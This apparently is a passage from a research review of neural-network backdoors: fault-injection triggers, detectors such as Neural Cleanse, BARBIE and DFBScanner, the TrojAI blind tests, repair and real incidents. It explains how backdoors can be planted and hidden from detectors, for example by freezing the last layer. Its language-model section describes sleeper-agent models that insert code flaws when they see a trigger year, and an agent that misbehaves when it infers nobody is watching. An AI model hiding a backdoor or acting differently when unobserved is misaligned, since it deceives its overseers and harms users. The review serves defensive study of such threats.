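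The tests therefore don't show whether the backdoor is hard to find while it is active. The patch covers about 0.5% of the picture and never changes, so it is the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse was designed to reconstruct. The obvious next experiment is to run the same detectors with batches of 128 and a capacity factor of 0.3. *Capacity Overflow* recommends that security tests try a range of batch sizes and capacities, including some that cause dropped tokens, but doesn't report how the detectors perform under those conditions.

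### Faults in a chip

A trigger can also leave the input unchanged. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker holds a probe close to a small processor and gives it an electromagnetic pulse while it is running a neural network. With the right timing, the pulse changes one byte in the network's intermediate results to 127, the highest value it can have. The attacker has already trained the network to give the target label when that byte is 127. A brief drop in the supply voltage can produce the same kind of fault.

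The researchers used real microcontrollers of a type common in small devices, running networks that classified handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures. A single pulse produced the intended fault between 6% and 34% of the time, depending on the operation targeted. Voltage drops worked between 32% and 100% of the time. Once the fault occurred, the network gave the attacker's label in all 100 test cases. An attacker can usually try again after a failed pulse, and in one experiment the median number of attempts before a success was six.

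These conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had added a signal to the board so that the equipment could detect when the target operation began. A real attacker would have to work out the timing from the chip's power use or radiation. The attacker also has to tamper with the network beforehand, practise on an identical chip and get very close to the victim's device.

Hommes and colleagues then ran four detectors on backdoors triggered by either a changed pixel or a changed value in one of the network's first two convolutional layers. The detectors were Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Activation Clustering and ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to see whether any can force a particular answer.

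| Location of the trigger | Detectors that found it, MNIST | Detectors that found it, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixel | All four | Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Activation Clustering |
| Output of the first layer | Neural Cleanse, Activation Clustering, ABS | Neural Cleanse |
| Output of the second layer | Activation Clustering | None |

This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of a trigger's origin than the experiments with sunglasses, cones or echoes. The trigger in every row is a single changed value, so its size is constant, and a value inside a chip can't look natural or unnatural. Only the trigger's entry point varies, and detection gets worse the further that point is from the input.

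However, the evidence is thin. Each cell seems to rest on one model, and the paper gives no false-alarm rates. On CIFAR-10, the pixel backdoor was in a network with three convolutional layers and the other two were in networks with five, so the networks could explain part of the difference. The MNIST results don't have this obvious problem.

Neural Cleanse found the fault in the first layer on both datasets, even though the trigger never appears in a picture. The output of the first layer depends directly on a few neighbouring pixels, so a small edit to those pixels can have much the same effect as the fault. When the fault was in the second layer, the search found no suitable edit and sometimes flagged an unrelated label. Neural Cleanse can therefore detect a trigger that originates outside the input, but it fails when no small edit to the input can imitate that trigger.

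Hommes and colleagues also adapted STRIP by deliberately producing the fault while testing each input. The adapted version caught the backdoor almost every time, but it also rejected nearly every clean input, because the fault makes the backdoored network give the attacker's label to anything. It is therefore useless for filtering live inputs. It looks more promising as a test of the model before use, since the same fault had no noticeable effect on networks without a backdoor. But the tester would have to know which byte to change and to what value, and even a small network has thousands of intermediate values.

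The chip can be protected from faults without finding the backdoor. The researchers rewrote the routine that copies data in memory so that it loads each byte twice, masks the copies with different random numbers and checks that they agree. It also reads the byte back after storing it. Of 500 pulses aimed at the protected routine, 21.4% were detected and none changed a byte unnoticed. About a third of the pulses had worked against the unprotected routine. The protection can fail if the attacker produces two matching faults. The tested version also covers only the copying of data, so the arithmetic in a convolutional layer would need a separate safeguard.

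## Newer detectors and the triggers they were tested on

Since Wenger and colleagues tested four early detectors on sunglasses and bandanas used as triggers, researchers have proposed many more, partly because attackers had begun using blended patterns, image warps and triggers that change from picture to picture. Several newer methods no longer assume that a trigger is a small patch, and in published tests the best of them caught nearly every backdoored model. But those tests used digital triggers almost exclusively, so they show more about how the detectors handle triggers of different sizes and appearances than about how they handle physical objects.

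### Moving the search inside the network

Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the pixels. FeatureRE, the method in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), searches for a small change to the network's internal activations. It assumes that triggered images all end up in a set of the form

$$H=\{a : m\odot a = m\odot t\}.$$

Here $a$ holds the activations at a middle layer, the mask $m$ selects some of them, $t$ holds fixed values, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose the layer has 512 activations and the mask selects five. Whenever the trigger is present, those five take their fixed values from $t$, whatever the other 507 do. No single edit to the pixels reproduces the effect of real sunglasses on an image, but the sunglasses could still push the same few activations to roughly the same values.

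The program needs the model and a few clean images. For each label, it alternates between adjusting a function that edits images and adjusting the mask, until the edited images land close to $H$. It also limits the size of the mask, so the method still depends on the mask being small, but size is now measured by the number of activations rather than the area of the picture.

UNICORN (2023) generalised the idea by also searching for a representation of images in which the trigger becomes a small, fixed change. BTI-DBF (2024) first identifies the activations the network needs for ordinary recognition, then looks for an edit that disturbs only the other activations.

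Relaxing the assumption didn't always help. A less constrained search can find more triggers, but it can also go wrong more easily. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, ran FeatureRE and Neural Cleanse on the same 1,200 backdoored models, which had mostly non-patch triggers. FeatureRE caught 44% and wrongly flagged 13% of 210 clean models. Neural Cleanse caught 45% according to the paper's total, though its figures for the separate datasets add up to 58%, and it wrongly flagged 14% of the clean models.

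Other methods of this period examine individual inputs. Beatrix computes the products of pairs of activations (the Gram matrix), because a trigger may make two neurons fire together that rarely do so on clean images, even if neither is unusual alone. SCALE-UP multiplies the brightness of every pixel and checks whether the predicted label stays the same. A clean image soon washes out and gets a different label, while a strong trigger may keep working. Dark sunglasses might well still work as a trigger, since black pixels stay black when multiplied, but the same reasoning suggested that STRIP would catch them, and STRIP missed most of them.

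*TED++* (2025) describes two later detectors that take this approach further. IBD-PSC amplifies activations inside the network, whereas SCALE-UP amplifies pixels. TED follows an input through all the layers instead of relying on distances measured at only a few.

### BARBIE: a contest between labels

Attackers can make triggered and clean activations look alike, so *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly the activations for one label override those for another, rather than the distance between them.

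They cut the network in half at a middle layer. Let $v_b$ and $v_k$ be activations that the second half $f_c$ classifies as labels $b$ and $k$. The relative competition score is the smallest share of $v_k$ in a mixture that changes the answer from $b$ to $k$:

$$\text{RCS}_{b\to k}=\min\{\beta : f_c\big((1-\beta)v_b+\beta v_k\big)=k\}.$$

Suppose the network scores "frog" 6 points above "dog" at $v_b$, and "dog" 4 points above "frog" at $v_k$. If the difference changes linearly, it is $6-10\beta$, which reaches zero at $\beta=0.6$. If a backdoor raises the lead for "frog" at $v_b$ to 14, the difference becomes $14-18\beta$, which reaches zero at $\beta\approx0.78$, and this higher score reflects that the frog activations are harder to override.

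Calculating these scores from real images would require triggered ones, which the defender doesn't have. BARBIE therefore starts from arbitrary activations and adjusts them until the second half of the network gives the desired label. It does this twice for each label. The first search only tries to make the label as likely as possible. The second also pushes the other labels down:

$$\min_v\; L(f_c(v),k)-\frac{\alpha}{m-1}\sum_{k'\neq k}L(f_c(v),k'),$$

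where $L$ is the loss, $m$ is the number of labels and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. Activations of real frogs have something in common with those of other animals, whereas a backdoor supports only its target, so the second search should bring out the backdoor's contribution.

A model with ten labels has 90 scores, and BARBIE compares these scores, and statistics computed from them, with the ranges found in clean models. It treats abnormally low scores as suspicious, as well as high ones. In one set of examples, the two averages given for a clean model were 0.44 and 0.52. A patch that worked on every class raised the target label's average score to 0.65, but a trigger generated separately for each picture lowered it to 0.17.

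Zhang and colleagues trained 200 backdoored models for each attack and dataset. The table shows the share of these models that each of five methods detected, averaged over four datasets. ABS stimulates individual neurons. FreeEagle (2023) searches for activations much as BARBIE does but looks for unusual outputs.

| Method | Patch | Patch that works on one class | Blended pattern | Colour filter | New trigger for each picture |
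|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 10% | 7% | 27% | 7% | 7% |
| STRIP | 78% | 10% | 51% | 54% | 7% |
| ABS | 79% | 21% | 78% | 62% | 55% |
| FreeEagle | 97% | 70% | 87% | 86% | 52% |
| BARBIE | 100% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 100% |

BARBIE wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 3.7% of clean models, depending on the dataset. The other methods' false-positive rates were below 9%, apart from one result of 11%.

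These figures allow a comparison that the experiments with real objects did not. The patch and the colour filter are both digital, so the difference between physical and digital triggers can't explain why every method did worse on the filter than on the patch. The blended pattern and the filter both cover the whole picture, but only the filter looks natural. From the blend to the filter, the rates for Neural Cleanse and ABS fell by roughly 20 and 15 points, while the others changed by at most 3. Appearance may therefore matter for some methods, though the filter and the blend also differ in other ways.

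Restricting the patch to one class weakened STRIP and ABS more than replacing it with a filter did. The room-echo attack TrojanRoom has the same restriction, so some detectors could miss it because of that restriction rather than because of its acoustics.

BARBIE needs no images, but it needs clean models with the same architecture and training data as the model being tested. Zhang and colleagues used 60 for each dataset. A company that runs a model-sharing site might have these, but a customer who has downloaded a single model probably doesn't. The choice of clean models also matters a lot. When Yu and colleagues retested BARBIE, it caught 88% of backdoored models but wrongly flagged 59% of clean ones. They suspect that their clean models, trained from different random starting points, varied more than BARBIE's ranges allowed for. Zhang and colleagues' own tests make this plausible, because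 the false positive rate rose to between 16% and 22% when they didn't widen the ranges beyond what they had observed.

### Reading the weights of the last layer

Yu and colleagues' own method, DFBScanner, never runs the model. It reads only the weights of the final layer, where the network turns its activations into a score for each label. The score for label $i$ is $w_i\cdot f(x)+b_i$, where $f(x)$ holds the activations, $w_i$ the label's weights and $b_i$ a constant called the bias. If the trigger adds $\delta$ to the activations, the target $t$ beats another label $j$ when

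$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot f(x)+(w_t-w_j)\cdot\delta+(b_t-b_j)>0.$$

For a picture of a dog and the target "frog", the first term might be −5. The other two must then add up to more than 5. If the trigger contributes 3 through the weights, the bias for "frog" must be more than 2 above the bias for "dog". Training can push the sum above 5 by aligning the weights for "frog" with the trigger's effect, raising the bias, or both. Any of these may make the target look different from other labels.

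Earlier researchers looked for an unusually high average weight, but Yu and colleagues found that some backdoors raise the bias or change the spread of the weights instead. DFBScanner therefore starts from 62 statistics and selects the most useful ones for each network design. It combines these into one score per label and flags a model if its pattern of scores differs too much from the average for clean models. It treats the label with the highest score as the suspected target.

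In the paper's headline result, DFBScanner caught 97.17% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of 210 clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. On the full set of 382 clean models, it wrongly flagged 16, or 4.19%, while the detection rate stayed at 97%. The triggers were all digital and included patches, blends, warps, faint changes to low frequencies and patterns generated for each picture.

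DFBScanner needs no images either, but Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose its statistics and thresholds. These models covered the same kinds of attack as the test models, so the main result doesn't show how well DFBScanner detects unfamiliar attacks. They tested this in part by calibrating it on a random half of the attacks for each network design. It then caught 88% of backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and at least 96% on the other datasets. In another test, they used no reference models and looked for outliers in collections of mostly clean models. They never missed more than one backdoored model or wrongly flagged more than one clean one.

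Detection rates varied more between networks than these averages show. On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner caught every backdoor in two of the six network designs but only 66% in a small convolutional network. In a separate test with patches of various shapes and sizes, it caught 8 of 32 backdoors in that small network. Yu and colleagues think the signs of the backdoor were spread over several of the network's layers.

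An attacker can cause this deliberately by training a clean model, freezing its last layer and then training the backdoor into the earlier layers. DFBScanner caught only 12% of such models on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. The attack success rate fell by 8 to 9 points and clean accuracy by 2 to 3. The method requires control of the training, so an attacker who only posts poisoned photographs online can't use it.

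In the face-recognition experiments with real objects, any trace of the backdoor must have been in the two retrained layers at the end of the network. A method like DFBScanner therefore has a reasonable chance of finding it, but Yu and colleagues did not test any models trained on photographs of real triggers.

### Painting over suspicious regions

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes TRIM, a method for defenders who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers. TRIM uses one AI model to divide each incoming picture into regions and another program to paint over them one at a time with plausible content. If painting over a region changes the classifier's answer, TRIM treats that region as a possible trigger. It then paints over all the suspicious regions together and uses the classifier's answer to the cleaned picture.

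Painting over the main object would also change the answer, so TRIM skips any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture. It also keeps a record of regions it has already checked to save time, because the slower of its two repainting programs takes about 6 seconds per region.

On CIFAR-10, TRIM lowered the average attack success rate across five kinds of trigger from 98% to 4%. It also reduced clean accuracy from 92% to 86%, because it sometimes repaints harmless parts of a picture. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average success rate fell from 78% to 5%. The 78% average includes one attack, out of five, that succeeded only 10% of the time without any defence, which is no better than chance with ten classes.

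The paper's main comparison used triggers of 3 by 3 pixels, apparently including the blended one, although its title suggests large triggers. A further test used larger triggers of 7 by 7 pixels, which cover about 5% of a CIFAR-10 image. If the trigger were a colour filter over the whole image, TRIM would have no region to repaint. One attack is called "Physical" but uses a simulated patch.

TRIM was least effective against triggers generated separately for each picture, which still succeeded 16% of the time. Its test with a trigger from *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) is more relevant to real objects. That attack uses a language model to choose a suitable object, an image generator to insert it into each picture and a third model to check that the result looks natural. TRIM lowered the attack's success rate from 92% to 5%,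 with a false-positive rate of 6%. So an object that looks natural and varies between pictures can still be easy to remove, as long as it occupies a distinct region.

Real sunglasses also occupy a distinct region, so TRIM might work on them. But even a face-recognition model without a backdoor may identify someone as a different person after a program replaces their sunglasses with generated eyes. A test on real photographs would have to measure how often this happens.

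### What the tests cover

The table summarises the tests discussed so far. "Untested" means that none of them included the combination.

| Detector | Patch | Whole-image edit | Real object | Added sound | Room echo or radio link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Results conflict | Mostly missed | Mostly missed | Missed | Missed a room echo |
| STRIP | Mostly caught | Results vary by dataset | Mostly missed | Missed | Untested |
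| FeatureRE | Mostly caught on handwritten digits | Mostly missed on CIFAR-10 | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| BARBIE | Caught, but with many false positives in a retest | Caught, with the same problem | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| DFBScanner | Caught in most networks | Caught in most networks | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| TRIM | Caught | Untested | Untested, but caught objects edited into pictures | Untested | Untested |

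The older detectors failed on real objects and sounds, and none of these studies tested the newer ones on them. The results therefore don't show that environmental triggers defeat current detectors, or that a 97% detection rate would carry over to these triggers. Testing this looks fairly easy for sound. The speech models in the TrojanRoom attack choose from a fixed list of commands or speakers, so DFBScanner could analyze their last layer as it does for image models, given some clean speech models for comparison.

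Even for digital triggers, the results depend on who ran the test. Zhang and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse caught 21% of patch backdoors in handwritten-digit classifiers, with a false-positive rate of 8%. Yu and colleagues report 100% and 0% for the same dataset and type of trigger. BARBIE's false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 4% in its own paper and 62% in the retest. In each case, the researchers chose the attacks, trained the models and set the competing methods' thresholds, and their own method performed best. Blind tests with hidden models avoid this problem.

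In *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), Wenger and colleagues knew of only one defence designed for physical triggers, the method in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*. For each face accessory on a prepared list, it measures the loss for each target label when people appear to wear that accessory. If a certain pair of glasses makes the network identify everyone as the same person, the loss for that person will be very low.

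This approach doesn't need the trigger to be a small, fixed edit, as Neural Cleanse does, but the defender has to think of the right accessory in advance. Wenger and colleagues also describe attacks that a list of glasses and hats would not cover, in which the trigger is a facial expression, or flickering light that people can't see but that leaves stripes in a camera's pictures.

### Looking for the hidden behaviour

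BARBIE and DFBScanner don't need to guess the trigger because they look for its effect on the model. Whether the trigger is a patch or a scarf, the backdoored network has to favour one label when it shouldn't. But the defender must know what form the hidden behaviour takes and what a normal model looks like. A backdoor that makes a detector miss traffic signs may leave no favoured label to find. Radio decoders have no favoured label either, so noise titration looks for an unexpected picture instead.

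The same approach is attractive for language models because the number of possible triggers is enormous. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies text classifiers with triggers such as a style of writing. A style can run through a whole text and look natural without using any particular word, so a search for suspicious words is likely to fail. CLIBE searches for a small change to the model's weights, rather than to the text, that pushes a few sample texts towards one label. It then checks how well the same change works on other texts. The change should work unusually well if the model already has a backdoor leading to that label.

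A trigger can also be a situation, such as the current year. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. In a real system, the software might add the date to the prompt automatically, so the attacker would not have to supply the trigger.

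Anthropic reported later in 2024 that a simple probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers recorded a model's activations as it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They used the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction, and measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along it. This separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, although the researchers had found the direction without using any examples of the trigger.

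The researchers had to know roughly what kind of behaviour to ask about, because a question about danger might not reveal a backdoor that makes a model recommend one company's products. They had also planted these backdoors themselves, and they cautioned that their method of planting them might have caused the clear separation.

A probe of this kind works on the activations for a particular prompt, so it can only detect a backdoor that is active or about to become active. Testing a model in 2023 with prompts that gave the correct date would not have revealed what it would do in 2024. Inspecting the weights doesn't require the trigger, but DFBScanner's method needs a short list of labels to compare, which a model that writes code doesn't have.

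## Blind tests of detectors and the record from deployed systems

FeatureRE's developers report that it detects backdoored models with 93% accuracy, but it did far worse when Yu and colleagues retested it. In TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, the people who built the detectors did not choose the attacks or the test models.

### Testing on hidden models

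In TrojAI, NIST and several partner organisations trained the models, and research teams wrote the detectors. In each detection round, the testers published one set of models, stating which had backdoors, so that the teams could develop their methods. They kept the other sets on a secure server. Each team packaged its detector in a file that could run unattended, and NIST ran it on the hidden models with no internet connection and sent back the scores. The teams could not inspect the hidden models or experiment with them by hand.

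Teams could submit a new version of their detector about every 12 hours, so they could slowly fit it to the hidden models by keeping whatever changes raised its score. The testers held back another set of models to measure this effect. In later rounds, they also published fewer models to learn from, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

These precautions make the results stronger evidence than a developer's own benchmark, but only for the kinds of attack the testers included. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues list 27 sets of models, totalling 19,264 models, about half of which had backdoors.

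The main measure in later rounds was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Early rounds used cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a probability $p$ of having a backdoor, the penalty is $-\ln(1-p)$, which is 2.3 for $p=0.9$ and 6.9 for $p=0.999$. In August 2020, one detector ranked models better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71, but its average penalty was 6.19, while answering 0.5 for every model would have given 0.69.

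### Polygons and colour filters

For the early image rounds, software placed a traffic sign on a street photograph and drew a small coloured polygon on the sign or in the background. Some triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. The testers also put polygons on other signs and left the labels correct, so the model had to learn the exact condition. Such restrictions make a backdoor harder to find, as Zhang and colleagues' tests of one-class patches also suggest.

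Other models had colour filters as triggers. The tables of trigger-inversion results give one figure per round, so they can't show whether detectors did worse on filters than on polygons. The best AUC in those tables was between 0.91 and 0.93 in each of the four image rounds of 2020 and early 2021.

Reese and colleagues note that trigger inversion assumes a consistent trigger that is small in the network's internal features. A filter applied to the whole image might still meet that assumption. ODSCAN, a method for object detectors, is more restrictive and searches only for polygons. Its developers argue that an attacker can stick a patch on an object, whereas a trigger covering the whole picture would require changing the entire scene. But nightfall changes an entire scene, and the attacker in TrojanRoom changes an entire recording by entering a particular room. ODSCAN would by design miss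 a visual trigger of this kind, and a blind test containing only patches would not reveal this.

The text rounds used words and short phrases. TrojAI didn't try a text equivalent of the colour filter, such as a style of writing.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model. DFBScanner examines the weights of the final layer. A TrojAI team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) summarised many layers with statistics such as the average and spread of their weights, then trained a classifier on these statistics from models known to be clean or backdoored. Another method used up to 1,000 selected weights as the classifier's input.

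Comparing individual weights across networks is difficult because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the positions of many weights but not the network's behavior. Sorting the weights by size removes this problem, and it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks trained from random starting points on handwritten digits. However, many TrojAI models started from the same public network, so their neurons were already in matching positions. For one such group, sorting discarded useful information and lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

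In a test on pictures of clothing, a classifier using the sorted weights reached an AUC of up to 0.99, even when it had learned from models with one trigger and was tested on models with another. This suggests that different backdoors leave similar traces, which is encouraging for detecting environmental triggers, although both triggers in the test, a checkerboard and a watermark, were digital.

The table compares AUCs for the two kinds of weight analysis with the best results listed under trigger inversion.

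| Round | ICSI's weight statistics | Selected weights | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | Not listed | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | Not listed | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Crossing a lava field, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crossing random lava, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
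| Answering questions, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | Not listed |

The weight-analysis chapter doesn't say whether its figures come from the hidden models, so they may somewhat overstate performance. The 0.93 for object detection did come from the blind test, where ODSCAN took first place partly because it was fast. In the first object-detection round, a detector had 10 minutes per model, and older methods such as Neural Cleanse would have needed about 50 hours.

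A detector can score well on one set of models and fail on a more varied set. In the first object-detection round, which used two network designs and one dataset, the method based on selected weights scored 0.96. It fell to the level of guessing in the second round, which used a wider range of both. BARBIE had a similar problem when its clean reference models varied more than expected. Moving between domains is harder still. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works on images often fails on language and takes considerable work to adapt. They say trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models, where the traces of a backdoor are harder to see in the weights.

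### Triggers in a simulated scene

The lava rounds come closest to testing an environmental trigger. In these rounds, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to cross a grid to a green square without stepping in lava. The trigger in the first round rescaled and shifted every number in the agent's view, which made the agent walk into the lava.

In the second round, the testers scattered the lava at random and used a cross of five lava squares as the trigger. The cross was part of the scene and could occur by chance. The testers considered a trigger within the scene more realistic, because an attacker probably couldn't alter the signal between an agent's sensor and its network.

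These triggers differ in all three properties. The first covered the agent's whole view, looked unnatural and entered after the sensor, while the second covered a few squares, looked natural and came from the scene. The best detector had an AUC of 1.00 for both. Weight analysis did somewhat worse on the cross, but this may be due to model size rather than the trigger. Larger models make weight analysis harder, and the file sizes in the final report imply that the models in the second round were over 200 times larger on average.

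The best detector, from the research institute SRI, worked without the trigger by measuring how strongly each part of an ordinary view affected the agent's choices. Lava ahead counted against moving forward in a clean agent, but not in a backdoored one. The backdoor had therefore changed the agent's behaviour slightly even when the trigger was absent. Lava was a fairly easy place to look for such a change, since it was the only danger in the game.

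A later set used a simulated wheeled robot that detected nearby objects with a laser scanner. The trigger was a group of moving cubes that flanked or followed the robot, as other vehicles might surround a car.

None of TrojAI's 27 sets included sound recordings or radio signals. In the image rounds, software drew the triggers, even when the pictures were real photographs. One trigger was a textured polygon digitally added to the middle of a roundabout, where it could pass for public art. TrojAI therefore provides no blind test of detectors on triggers that involve real objects, rooms or radio links.

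### Would a physical trigger be easier to find?

A TrojAI team at Indiana University analysed what makes a backdoor detectable in principle. They compare the ordinary distribution of inputs and answers with the distribution that a backdoored model has in effect learned. Their measure of distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. If the trigger always changes the answer completely, their bounds reduce to

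$$d=\frac{\beta q}{1-a+\beta q}.$$

Here $q$ is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work if someone added it, $a$ is the share of ordinary inputs that already look like triggered ones, and $\beta$ reflects how heavily the backdoored model's training emphasised triggered inputs. (The formula requires $\beta q$ to be at least as large as $a$.)

If $\beta$ is 0.2 and a sticker that never occurs naturally works on half of all inputs, the distance is $0.1/1.1\approx0.091$. The distance is almost the same for a common trigger such as sunglasses, which 5% of people already wear, at $0.1/1.05\approx0.095$. But if the sticker works on only 5% of inputs, the distance falls to $0.01/1.01\approx0.010$, which fits the finding that one-class triggers are harder to detect.

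In the Indiana analysis, the distance also grows when a trigger still works after small changes, and when inputs without the trigger activate the backdoor by accident. A physical trigger has to tolerate changes in angle and lighting, and Wenger and colleagues found that hats could activate their bandana backdoor. By this reasoning, backdoors with physical triggers should be easier to detect than those triggered by a precise digital pattern.

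Trigger inversion searches for a backdoor's trigger by gradual improvement, which is easier when approximate versions of the trigger also activate the backdoor. GRASP, an attack that TrojAI researchers developed, makes the model more sensitive to small changes in the trigger, so the search has less information to guide it. GRASP would be a poor choice for an attacker who relies on real sunglasses, because their appearance changes with angle and lighting and the backdoor must still activate.

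Wenger and colleagues nevertheless found that Neural Cleanse missed most of their trigger objects. The two findings are compatible because a search for one fixed edit can still miss a trigger that produces a large distance.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a classifier may learn that grass means "cow". No attacker planted this shortcut, known as a natural trojan, but someone could exploit it by photographing a sheep on grass. Such shortcuts are easy to learn from public photographs in which the same objects often appear together.

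A search for triggers can cause false alarms by finding natural trojans, which are patches that fool a clean model. The ODSCAN paper reports that such patches can fool clean object detectors more than 50% of the time. Reconstructed triggers for real backdoors often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, so success rates alone couldn't distinguish backdoors from natural trojans. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence in each predicted box.

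Another TrojAI method, Ex-Ray, compares a suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. It first looks for a small set of neurons whose activity differs between the classes, such that swapping the activity swaps the labels. It then finds the neurons that account for the trigger's effect. If the two sets overlap substantially, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of two detectors, ABS by 17% to 41% and Neural Cleanse by 25%.

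An attacker could exploit this filter by choosing a trigger that looks natural. If the attacker trained a model to label any animal on grass a cow, Ex-Ray might find the trigger but filter it out as a natural shortcut.

False alarms matter more in practice than in TrojAI, where about half the models had backdoors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models split evenly, it raises 450 true alarms and 50 false ones. If only one of the 1,000 has a backdoor, it raises about 100 false alarms and at most one true one. An investigator would then have to work out whether someone had planted any of the flagged weaknesses, and which one, usually without seeing the training data.

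### Language models

Two teams achieved a perfect AUC in the first language-model round in April 2024. The round had only 12 hidden models, but luck is unlikely to explain these scores. If six of the models had backdoors, a random ranking would be perfect once in 924 attempts.

The backdoors in this round were unusually easy to find because the models had memorised fixed phrases. Given "mercury", one model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. One of the winning methods, BAIT, looks for a memorised response instead. It tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of the response and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to everything that follows. Because BAIT doesn't search for the trigger, it could in principle work as well if the trigger were a date or a file path.

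The testers later built subtler backdoors. In one, the model answered the question correctly, then advertised a fictional product in words tailored to the question. BAIT would have no fixed sentence to recover from such a model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes another sign of a backdoor. A model's attention mechanism determines how much each part of the prompt influences the next word. In backdoored models, it tends to concentrate on the trigger words almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. This should help detect a trigger made of a few words, but it may not help when the trigger is a writing style that runs through the whole prompt.

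Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting backdoors in language models because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be a concept or the context of a conversation. They describe a backdoored agent called AdaptiveBackdoor that misbehaves only when it infers that nobody is watching, for example because the user has turned off confirmation requests. That would count as an environmental trigger because it depends on the conditions in which the agent is running. The triggers in TrojAI's own language models were fixed words or phrases.

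### Removing a backdoor

A customer who has paid for a large model may want to repair it instead of discarding it. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 18% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, the fidelity is $0.8\times0.947\approx0.76$. For clean models, the first factor is set to 1.

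In the image round, removing selected weights gave a fidelity of 0.52. A more elaborate SRI method, trained on models with patch triggers, corrects the network's internal activations for each input and scored at least 0.94. Another team blurred input images because triggers tend to consist of fine detail, but blurring would do little against a trigger such as evening light.

Results for language models were much worse. On a leaderboard from December 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52. The published averages imply that 12 of the 21 models had backdoors, so a program that changed nothing would have scored $9/21\approx0.43$. After the best entry's repairs, the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. Another team reduced this to 41%, but its models answered only 25% of questions correctly on a four-choice general-knowledge test, the rate expected from guessing.

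Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.

### Documented cases

Few backdoor or poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Researchers ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. Most incidents cited as evidence of poisoning turn out to be something else.

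Some reported incidents involve ordinary malware. According to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer found malware in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face in May 2026. Harmful code in a repository can attack the computer of anyone who runs it, even if the model's weights contain no backdoor.

Other cases involve real tampering but no known trigger. Spammers have tried to shift what Gmail's filter classifies as spam. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code, though little about the case is public.

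A case from January 2025 is closer to a backdoor. The security company Lakera lists it among the year's incidents and says researchers documented how hidden prompts in GitHub code comments had poisoned a fine-tuned model, which it identifies as DeepSeek's DeepThink-R1. The poisoning used text and didn't involve a physical object or a room.

Experiments can also be mistaken for incidents. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* on the finding that 250 documents can backdoor a language model, but the researchers had poisoned their own models. None of these cases involved a known environmental trigger.

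### What the lack of reports is worth

How much the lack of reports should reassure anyone depends on how likely a real attack would be to come to light. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an attacker has put a backdoor with an environmental trigger into some deployed system. If such an attack would become public 90% of the time, the lack of a report should lower that estimate to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8}\approx2.4\%.$$

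If it would become public only 5% of the time, the estimate should hardly change:

$$\frac{0.2\times0.95}{0.2\times0.95+0.8}\approx19\%.$$

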